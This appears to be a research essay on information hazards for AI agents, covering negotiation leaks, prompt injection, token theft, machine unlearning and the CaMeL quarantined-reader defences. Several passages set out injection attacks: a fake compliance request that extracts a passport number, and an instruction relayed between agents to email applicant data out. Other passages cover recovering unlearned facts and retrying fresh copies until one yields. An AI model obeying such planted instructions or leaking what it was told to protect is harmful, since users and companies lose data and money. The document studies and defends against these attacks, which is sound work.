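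To measure the effect of such a slip, Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the agent's first message and reran the same scenarios. For the two models tested, the user's gain fell by about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best deal an agent could properly get. That figure covers only cases where both versions reached a deal and the agent hadn't already revealed the limit by itself. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, by 18 percentage points for one model and 11 for the other.

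Real opponents might take less than Liu's scripted one, which offered exactly the limit once it learned it and never changed its offer. Liu notes that today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they know.

Telling agents to keep secrets helps only a little. In *MAGPIE* (2025), giving agents a list of private items they must not reveal and warning them of penalties if they did lowered the share of private information that leaked by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu gave one model stricter instructions, which reduced leaks and other breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

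An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. Suppose a buyer opens at $2,600 and reaches its limit after ten equal raises. If the first raise is $40, anyone who knows the rule can work out that the limit is $2,600 + 10 × $40 = $3,000. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations by an agent that followed a formula of this kind. Programs given the whole negotiation estimated the limit closely in 82–83% of cases, while always guessing the middle of the range would have been that close in about 10%.

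Adding random variation to the offers lowered the programs' success to 33–40%, though the programs had trained only on offers without it. It also lowered the share of successful negotiations from 97% to 90%. Language models are less regular than a formula but can have the same problem. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), buyers that concede quickly reveal how much they are willing to pay and leave more of the gain to the seller.

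Users could stop these leaks by not telling the agent their limit, but the agent would then have to ask them about each offer. If every disclosure reduces the agent's gain by 0.3 of the total available, an agent that reveals the limit in 80% of negotiations loses 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 on average. One that reveals it in 2% loses 0.006, hardly enough to justify the extra questions. The agents in Liu, Erdogan and Miceli-Barone's experiments always knew their limits, so the results don't show how well agents would bargain without knowing theirs.

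### When knowing the other side's limit backfires

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found the opposite of bargaining theory's prediction that an agent who knows the other side's limit will get most of the gain. They had two copies of the same model bargain over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. One copy knew the other's exact limit in some runs and only the range it came from in others. The table shows that copy's share of the available gain when the other copy knew only a range.

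| Model | Seller who knows a range | Seller who knows the exact limit | Buyer who knows a range | Buyer who knows the exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% | 28.7% | 52.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8% | 28.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 32.7% | 49.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% | 41.7% | 40.4% | 34.5% |

Every model did worse as both buyer and seller when it knew the other side's exact limit, so withholding that fact would have improved its result. If a bag of rice is worth $1 to the seller and $2 to the buyer, then at the observed rates a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller would get about $1.47 when it knows only a range for the buyer's limit and about $1.29 when it knows the exact limit.

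Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side made ambitious demands and the informed side conceded towards them. An ideal agent wouldn't have this problem, because it could ignore the exact limit and bargain as before. Training also seems able to remove the weakness. Rewarding a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for its gains as an informed buyer raised its share by 34–37 percentage points, but also made it less honest.

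Erdogan and colleagues gave information to both sides, and the results depended on the model and the market. In one game, two copies of a model traded two kinds of goods. Each copy knew either which good the other preferred or exactly how much the other valued each one. Knowing exact values lowered the combined gains of GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. In markets where the second GPT-6 Sol agent had more room to exploit the first, knowing exact values raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the first agent's by 22.5. With ten kinds of goods, where good trades are harder to find, knowing exact values increased the combined gains of nine of the ten models.

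In auctions, knowing how much everyone valued the goods led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to bid less, so trades that would have benefited both sides fell through. The gains of Claude Opus 5.5 agents dropped from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum. As with the two farmers and the forecast, this knowledge left the group worse off even though nobody meant any harm.

The simplest bargaining game allowed one offer, which the other side could only accept or refuse. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only that a profitable deal was possible, sellers who had to respond to an offer got 27.4% of the gain in the deals they made. When both sides knew each other's exact limits, responding sellers got 0.4%. Because a tiny gain is better than none, a perfectly rational responder would do no better unless it could convince the other side beforehand that it would refuse a low offer. The responder got so little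 because its opponent knew its limit, not because of what it knew itself, so an agent that reveals its limit can put itself in the same position.

### Lies and planted instructions

Agents lost more to false statements than to threats. In the approval settings of Smith and colleagues, deception raised approvals more than twice as much as coercion did. In the scheduling test, deception secured the preferred time in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended without a meeting. These losses came from false beliefs, so they aren't information hazards. The categories overlapped, however, since 42% of the coercion runs in the approval settings also contained a false claim.

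Liu measured planted instructions separately from disclosures of the limit. In some scenarios, the opponent's message contained an instruction to reveal the user's identity details or accept an offer. Agents obeyed in 5–57% of cases, depending on the model. Planted instructions raised the share of episodes with a breach of duty by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative opponent in the same scenario.

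A planted instruction can also exploit true information that an agent has. In one of Liu's cases, a message falsely claimed that a compliance check required the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. The false claim started the harm, but how bad it could get depended on what the agent knew, since an agent without the passport number couldn't have given it away. Checking the claim or keeping the number from the agent would have been enough to protect the customer.

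### Attacks on systems that hold keys

In August 2025, attackers broke into Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Drift used access tokens, digital keys that let one program use an account in another. The security company Admin By Request reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to take data from hundreds of companies' accounts with Salesforce, a service that stores customer records.

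Another theft reached the internet infrastructure company Vercel, which disclosed it in April 2026. A Vercel employee had signed up for a Context.ai product and given it full access to a work account. Arcade's *vercel contextai and the oauth hoarding problem* explains that the product let users connect AI agents to their other software, and that the system running it held the users' access tokens. NHI Management Group quotes Context.ai's statement that attackers had probably taken tokens belonging to some of its consumer users.

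The attackers used the employee's token to enter Vercel's internal systems. RH-ISAC, which shares security information between companies, relays Vercel's account of what followed in *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility*. The breach mainly exposed the credentials of a limited number of Vercel's customers, who had no say in whether Vercel's employee connected the account. A group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and allegedly offered the data for $2 million. If a buyer would pay that, a one-in-twenty chance of success would justify up to $100,000 in effort and risk.

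Both attacks fit the condition for stealing information, which is that the information is worth the effort and risk of getting it. Neither was an attempt to silence a witness. The attackers didn't need to frighten or persuade an AI model, and the models may never have read the tokens, because the software around a model often stores them. Ordinary software holding the same tokens would have been just as attractive. These incidents support the claim that holding something valuable attracts attacks whatever the holder's psychology, but they are weak evidence about language models in particular.

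### Who is harmed

One might object that the AI agent lost nothing in any of these cases. Users paid higher prices and got worse meeting times, and companies lost their data. If an agent has no stakes of its own, it can't be a victim, and calling this harm to the agent obscures who was hurt.

The objection is right about who bore the losses. Smith and colleagues accept that agents may not experience harm, but note that they depend on things such as tools, performance scores and the completion of their tasks. By the standard used for other hazards, an agent is worse off if it does worse at its assigned task. A negotiator that reveals its user's limit and gets a poorer deal has failed at its task. Liu judges agents by the legal duties of people who act for others. Someone who sells a client's house and reveals the lowest acceptable price has failed in the same way, even though the client bears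 the loss.

The same answer doesn't work as well for stolen tokens. An agent can go on sorting its user's email perfectly while a thief reads it. The theft makes the agent worse at its task only if that task includes protecting the account, or if someone shuts the agent down because of the theft. Context.ai took its product's systems offline after the attack, although it had already been phasing the product out. In these incidents, the knowing-too-much hazard fell mainly on the people the systems served.

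An agent with nothing at stake can still be attacked. A threatener can target its user, as Alice does with Bob's agent, and a thief can steal a token whether or not its holder would mind losing it. But an agent that bore some of the loss would have its own reason to refuse secrets it didn't need. Liu's simulated users gave their agents an average of 5.3 sensitive facts, and the models improperly revealed sensitive facts or documents in 3–33% of negotiations.

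## What deleting memories, copying and isolated reading can prevent

An agent that refuses to learn a secret can't reveal it, but it can't use it either. Software may have better options than refusing. A person can't unread a blackmail letter, but a program might delete its memory of the letter, return to a state saved before the letter came, or have a copy of itself read the letter first. Bostrom expects that software agents could easily copy themselves exactly, and that advanced ones might swap memories. If these operations work well, an AI could avoid many harms of knowing even if its mind has the weaknesses that cause them.

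### Where the information sits

Deletion has to reach every place that holds the information, and it means something different in each.

| Place | What deletion means | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training the model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen the fact, or training a new model without it | The fact in a hidden form, or other facts that imply it |
| Context | Removing the text, or starting a new conversation | Whatever the model wrote after reading it |
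| Stored notes | Erasing the note and everything made from it | Summaries, user profiles and search indexes |
| Logs and backups | Erasing files that the agent itself often can't reach | Files held by the developer or another company |
| Other copies of the agent | Repeating the deletion in each copy | Any fork that someone overlooked |
| The outside world | Usually impossible, though the agent can lose access | The original source |

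Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that a private fact can pass from a conversation into a summary and from there into a user's profile. Erasing the conversation leaves the fact in the summary and the profile. Even an agent with no trace of the fact in its weights or notes may look it up again.

A fact deleted from one place can also return from another. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes "backflow", in which an agent loses a fact from its notes, produces it again from its weights and writes it back. Summaries combine several sources, so erasing one that mentions the blackmail letter may also erase the only record of a customer's order.

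### Clearing the context

Apart from chance, a language model's next word depends only on its weights and its context. So if the system deletes from the context a letter the model has read, along with everything the letter influenced, the model is in the same state as if the letter had never arrived.

The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose an agent offers 90 for a used car, reads that the seller is desperate, lowers its offer to 70 and then deletes that message. The lower offer is still in the record, and the agent may infer from it that the seller is desperate. The agent could delete the offer too, but the seller has already seen it. In the simulated investment fund, models that took over a record of badly chosen trades often continued in the same direction, so deleting the emails that had led to those trades might not have helped.

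A gap in the record can also be informative. An agent that deletes every bad test result and keeps every good one can tell from a missing result that it was bad. To avoid this, the agent would have to delete both kinds, or delete on a fixed schedule.

Some companies already shorten long conversations by clearing old tool results or replacing the history with a summary, as Christian and Mazor (2026) note in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. Summarizing is a poor way to make a model forget harmful text if the model that writes the summary has read it.

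### Removing knowledge from the weights

Training a new model without the unwanted data would remove the data's influence, but it costs too much to do for every request. Developers therefore use machine unlearning, which changes the existing weights to make the model behave as if it had never seen the data. A common method reverses ordinary training, so that the model becomes less likely to give the right answer. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that someone must first identify what the model should forget and write it down as data. An agent that wants to forget a secret this way must therefore make or keep another copy of it temporarily.

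Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether unlearning methods remove knowledge from a model. They applied six methods to a model that scored 78.9% on the material it was supposed to forget. All six lowered the score, but one brief round of retraining on that material brought it back to about 77% for two of the methods they highlight. The model could have learned the material anew from this retraining. But retraining on unrelated text also restored knowledge, though more slowly, and the model can't have learned the forgotten material from that text.

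After many rounds of unlearning requests, some models also permanently lost knowledge they were supposed to keep. Xu and colleagues found one case that looked like lasting removal of only the intended material, a result they call exceptionally hard to achieve.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, recovered unlearned facts without retraining the model. They had a model memorize invented personal details for 400 fictitious people, then made it unlearn some of them. After one unlearning method, the model typically produced nonsense when asked for a postcode. Hu and colleagues then picked the letter or digit with the lowest probability each time, and recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. This worked because the unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking.

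That attack needs access to the model's internal probabilities, but other attacks only require asking the model questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which unlearned models output forgotten information when someone rephrased or translated a question. A model may also deduce a forgotten fact from others it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) warns that unlearning one fact often leaves related facts that imply it. For example, a model that has unlearned that Ann and Ben are siblings may still be able to name each one's parents.

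Whether it is enough to hide a fact in a model, rather than delete it, depends on the hazard. Hiding may be enough to prevent temptation or biased estimates, because a fact that never comes up in ordinary work can't cause either, even if an expert could extract it. It is not enough if someone steals the weights, because they could then extract the fact themselves.

Unlearning that works on a model's weights also doesn't guarantee that an agent using the model will forget. Lin and colleagues scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. In the model Qwen3-8B, one unlearning method reduced the score for authors the model was supposed to forget from 43.6% to 16.8%, the lowest of three methods. It also reduced the score for other authors from 43.4% to 19.1%. With stored memory and a search tool added, the score for the forgotten authors rose to 36.9%, the highest of the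 three. The reason is unclear. The agent hardly ever searched, and according to a note in the paper, the memory store held no record of the forgotten authors. The memory may have helped the model answer questions in general without supplying the missing facts.

### Letting a copy read first

Deletion comes after the agent has read something. In isolated reading, a separate copy takes the risk first:

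1. Before anyone opens the material, the main agent writes a question and a list of k permitted answers.
2. The system starts a copy that can read the material but has no tools, no way to send messages and no access to stored notes.
3. The copy reads the material and chooses an answer.
4. An ordinary program checks that the answer is on the list. If it isn't, the program returns a safe default.
5. The system deletes the copy and its context, and the main agent acts on the answer.

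An answer chosen from k options can convey at most log₂ k bits, however long the document is, so a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit and a choice from eight at most three. This limit applies to each question, so the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions could distinguish more than a million documents. The program also has to return every answer after the same delay, because a copy that took longer over threatening letters would leak information.

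A few bits can be enough to make a good decision. In the example of the two projects, a copy that read the report and returned only "safe" or "risky" would raise the agent's average from 5 to 7, as much as if the agent had read the report. More generally, an agent choosing among k options gets the full value of the information for that decision if a trustworthy copy with the same goals reads the information and names the best option.

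This can even be better than both reading and not reading. Suppose the person from the earlier example can enjoy a pleasure worth 6 on Tuesday at a later cost of 2, 8 or 20, each equally likely. On Tuesday she multiplies that cost by 0.65 because it isn't immediate.

| What she does | What happens on Tuesday | Average result by Monday's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | The expected cost of 10 feels like 6.5, so she abstains | 0 |
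| Looks | She indulges if the cost is 2 or 8 | 0.67 |
| Has a copy look on Monday and say "indulge" or "abstain" | She indulges only if the cost is 2 | 1.33 |

When she hears "Abstain", she learns only that the cost is 8 or 20. The average of 14 feels like 9.1 to her, so she follows the advice. If she knew the cost was 8, she would give in. A human friend could advise her without revealing the exact cost, but an emulation of her could use a copy that shared her tastes and had nothing to gain by misleading her.

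The bit limit can't keep out a harmful fact that fits in one bit, such as the result of a Huntington's test or the winner of a match. The list of answers therefore has to leave out the harmful fact itself. A planted instruction might control the copy's choice, so every answer on the list should also be one that would do little harm if the main agent received it wrongly.

### Quarantined readers in use

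Widely used systems already have a looser version of this arrangement. A main agent gives a task to a sub-agent, which reads the documents in its own context and reports back. The report is usually free text, so it can pass an alarming claim or a planted instruction to the main agent almost as well as the documents themselves could.

Simon Willison proposed a stricter design, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model sees only the user's request and decides what to do, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted material. CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. The privileged model writes a short program for the whole task before the quarantined model reads the material. Separate software runs the program and tracks where every value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, an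 instruction planted in the material can only change the value of a variable and can't direct the privileged model.

In CaMeL, the quarantined model can return a whole page rather than a few bits, but the privileged model never sees it. CaMeL is meant to stop planted instructions, which aren't information hazards. But an insult, a misleading number or a record of bad behaviour couldn't influence the privileged model's plan either, because the privileged model makes its plan before the reading starts.

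In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a weakness when several such agents work together. In their example, a user asks the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the applicant database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. One agent reads the database and passes the text to a coordinating agent, and neither obeys the instruction. The coordinating agent then includes the text in its request to a third agent, which treats every request as trustworthy and emails the data to the outsider.

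Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested five models, each on 949 tasks that contained an attack. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for most of the successful attacks without CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might.

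The protection can reduce how often a system completes its tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of an unprotected system. Peters-Gill and colleagues used a different set of tasks that required several agents, and found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest.

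This drawback arises partly because the privileged model plans without seeing the material. It has to write a program for handling that material, so it needs the format in advance, and it can't change its plan in response to something surprising in a document. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 works on defences against planted instructions. It found that most defences couldn't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads, and that 33 of the 41 needed extra computing.

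The material can still influence what happens. If the program pays invoices under $500 and queries larger ones, it will pay a forged invoice for $499 unless another rule stops it. CaMeL keeps the agent to a program that the privileged model wrote beforehand. It can also check each action against security rules, such as a ban on emailing private data to people who aren't allowed to see it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such rules.

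### Copies that know less

A copy can also help by lacking information the main agent already has. Christian and Mazor gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, varying the race and gender in the descriptions. They measured how far each answer moved, in log-odds of a "yes", from the same model's answer when the description mentioned neither. A shift of 1.34 could raise the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 79%.

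| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full description | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A censored description as well, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced the overall advantage of some groups over others, but they moved individual answers further from what the model would have said without the information. Even the censored description didn't help, because the original was still in the context. These models have the same trouble as people who try to recall what they thought before they knew how an event turned out.

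Christian and Mazor then showed the models the answer of a fresh copy that had read only the censored description. The models mostly adopted that answer, and their answers no longer significantly favoured any group. But the researchers had censored the descriptions for them. When the models could call a copy themselves, they did so in at most 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if they didn't know them. GPT-4.1 often revealed the person's gender to its copy by using a pronoun.

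The main agent can also overrule its copy. In a second experiment, a user described both sides of a dispute and asked which was right. A copy that didn't know which side was the user's gave a verdict, which GPT-4.1 accepted in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. Both accepted it less often when it went against the user. The protection is complete only if the copy's answer is final. Both models are old, and newer ones might ignore information better or call their copies more reliably.

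### Matching the operation to the hazard

Deletion and isolated reading suit some hazards much better than others.

| Hazard | Deleting after reading | Having a copy read first |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Works if it happens before the agent acts | The copy can name the best option without the tempting details |
| Bias | Works if the distorted estimates go too | Works well, as does a copy that never sees the biasing fact |
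| Distress | Stops the effect on later work, but doesn't undo anything the agent felt | Spares the main agent, though the copy may be distressed instead |
| Spoilers | Restores the surprise completely | The copy can say whether a match is worth watching without saying who won |
| Blackmail | Deters nobody unless the blackmailer knows about it | The copy may be as willing to pay as the original |
| Knowing too much | Removes the motive for an attack only if the attacker believes it | Adds another holder, at least until the system deletes the copy |

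The first four hazards depend on what goes on inside the agent, so changing the agent's information can be enough to prevent them. Distress is a partial exception because a copy's distress matters if the copy has any well-being. A distressed copy may also choose its answer badly, but without tools it can't blackmail an executive or delete anyone's files.

Isolated reading does not protect against blackmail, because the copy that reads the letter has the same goals as the original. If paying 6 is better than losing 10, the copy will recommend paying, just as the main agent would have chosen to pay after reading the letter itself. Removing "pay" from the copy's possible answers would work, but this is a commitment to refuse, so the blackmailer has to know about it.

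Isolated reading at least loses fewer useful letters than leaving all mail unopened, because a copy can pass them on and discard the threats. The blackmailer will then try to disguise his demand as an invoice. He profits if more than one letter in six brings a payment, so if every demand that gets through is paid, the copy has to catch more than five in six to make sending them unprofitable.

### Proving that something is gone

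Someone who wants to silence a witness may attack her even if she says she has forgotten, because he may not believe her. In the earlier example, attacking meant a loss of 15 for the attacker but reduced his expected loss from the secret coming out by 20. Suppose the holder says it has deleted the secret, and that a complete deletion would reduce the risk as much as an attack. If the attacker thinks the deletion is complete with probability v, attacking reduces his expected loss by 20 × (1 − v), so he holds back if v is above 0.25. If attacking a program means a loss of only 2, he holds back only if v is above 0.9.

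It's hard to assure a user that a provider has removed his data from a model. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes an audit that compares the probabilities the original and changed models assign to the same text. If the provider has removed the user's data, the changed model should assign that data a much lower probability than the original does, while the two models' probabilities for all other text should match.

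Tiwary and colleagues judged eleven unlearning methods by four tests: whether this audit shows a clear difference, whether outsiders can detect that something is missing, how well the model forgets, and how much other knowledge it keeps. No method passed all four, and three failed only because they damaged other knowledge.

The second test matters because evidence that an agent deleted data is also evidence that it once had the data. An attacker who had never suspected the agent of knowing his secret might start to suspect it after seeing proof of the deletion.

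The audit wouldn't convince a determined attacker that the secret is gone. The provider computes it, so outsiders have to trust the provider. A small probability for the right answer doesn't prove that the answer is gone, as Hu and colleagues showed with postcodes. In the system that Tiwary and colleagues propose, the original model still drafts the answers, and a filter rejects any that the audit would flag. That may protect a user's privacy in ordinary use, but the secret remains on the provider's computers. Inspecting one model also can't rule out a backup elsewhere.

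### Copies also help the attacker

An attacker who can start fresh copies of an agent can keep trying until one gives in. If each copy yields with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies yields is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each copy has a 2% chance of yielding to an attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance reaches about 50% after 35 attempts. To keep it below 10% over 100 attempts, each copy's chance of yielding would have to be no more than about 0.1%.

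A person who faced the same trick a hundred times would remember the earlier attempts and become suspicious. Each fresh copy of an AI model sees the trick for the first time, while the attacker remembers which wording came closest to working. The attacker doesn't need to steal the model to do this if he can open new conversations. A shared log that counted suspicious attempts would help the defender, but it would also keep some memory of them.

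The attacker can also test threats on isolated copies before he writes to the original, as a blackmailer could with the readable programs.

When every fork of an agent holds a secret, a thief has more places to steal it from. If the thief has an independent 1% chance of getting it from each copy, ten copies raise the overall chance to almost 10%. To limit this risk, an agent should fork before learning the secret, let only one copy read it, and delete that copy soon afterwards.

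### Forgetting the reason for caution

An agent that deletes a painful memory may also lose what it learned from it. Suppose an agent loses money to a fraudulent shop and deletes the memory because it was distressing. If it later comes across the shop's low prices again, it has no reason to avoid buying. In Anthropic's programming experiment, clearing each failed attempt from the context might have kept activation along the "desperate" direction from rising, but the model could then have repeated the same failure indefinitely.

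The agent could keep a short warning, such as "don't buy from this shop", and delete the rest. This is a form of isolated reading in which the reader is the agent's past self. The agent has to trust a warning it can no longer check, and it may investigate the shop out of curiosity and relearn what it deleted.

Garcia designed an agent that loses points for learning about its hidden goal, and he rules out deleting that knowledge so that the loss is permanent. If the agent could delete it, the agent would have much less reason to avoid the corrections that reveal the goal.

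Other people may also control the agent's memory. An operator could erase evidence of their own misconduct, and an intruder could remove a warning or insert a false one. Someone could restore the agent from a backup made before it discovered an attack. If an agent records its promises in notes, anyone who can edit the notes can release it from those promises, which makes them less credible. Like the prisoner with the worm in his brain, an agent that knows this can't treat a missing memory as good evidence that nothing happened.

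### Do people have anything similar?

People already arrange for someone else to know things. In a blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug, and a third party keeps the list. A judge who has seen something improper can withdraw and be replaced by one who hasn't. A secretary can open an employer's hostile mail and pass on only what needs an answer. These arrangements work roughly like a quarantined reader or a blinded copy.

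An AI's copy differs from a human delegate mainly in degree. A human delegate may misunderstand what the employer wants, have other loyalties, or gossip. A copy starts with the same goals and skills as the original, a program can limit its answer to a single word, and the system can delete it afterwards. Copies are also cheap enough to use for every email, whereas few people could pay someone to read all of theirs. But a copy shares the original's blind spots, while two judges with different backgrounds may catch each other's mistakes.

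Unlike a person, an AI model can be returned to the state it was in before it learned something. A juror who has heard an illegal recording can only try to set it aside. A system can remove the recording from a model's context, and if nothing derived from it remains, the model will judge the case as if it had never heard the recording. The system can also run the same model with and without the recording to see what difference it made, which nobody can do with a juror.

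Deleting a model's memories doesn't remove what it learned in training. Even after unlearning, that knowledge often stays and comes back under the right conditions, much like a thought a person tries to suppress. Restoring an earlier copy would also work on a mind with human psychology. An emulation of a person's brain might grieve and crave exactly as that person did, but its operators could still restore it from a copy saved before it learned what caused those feelings.
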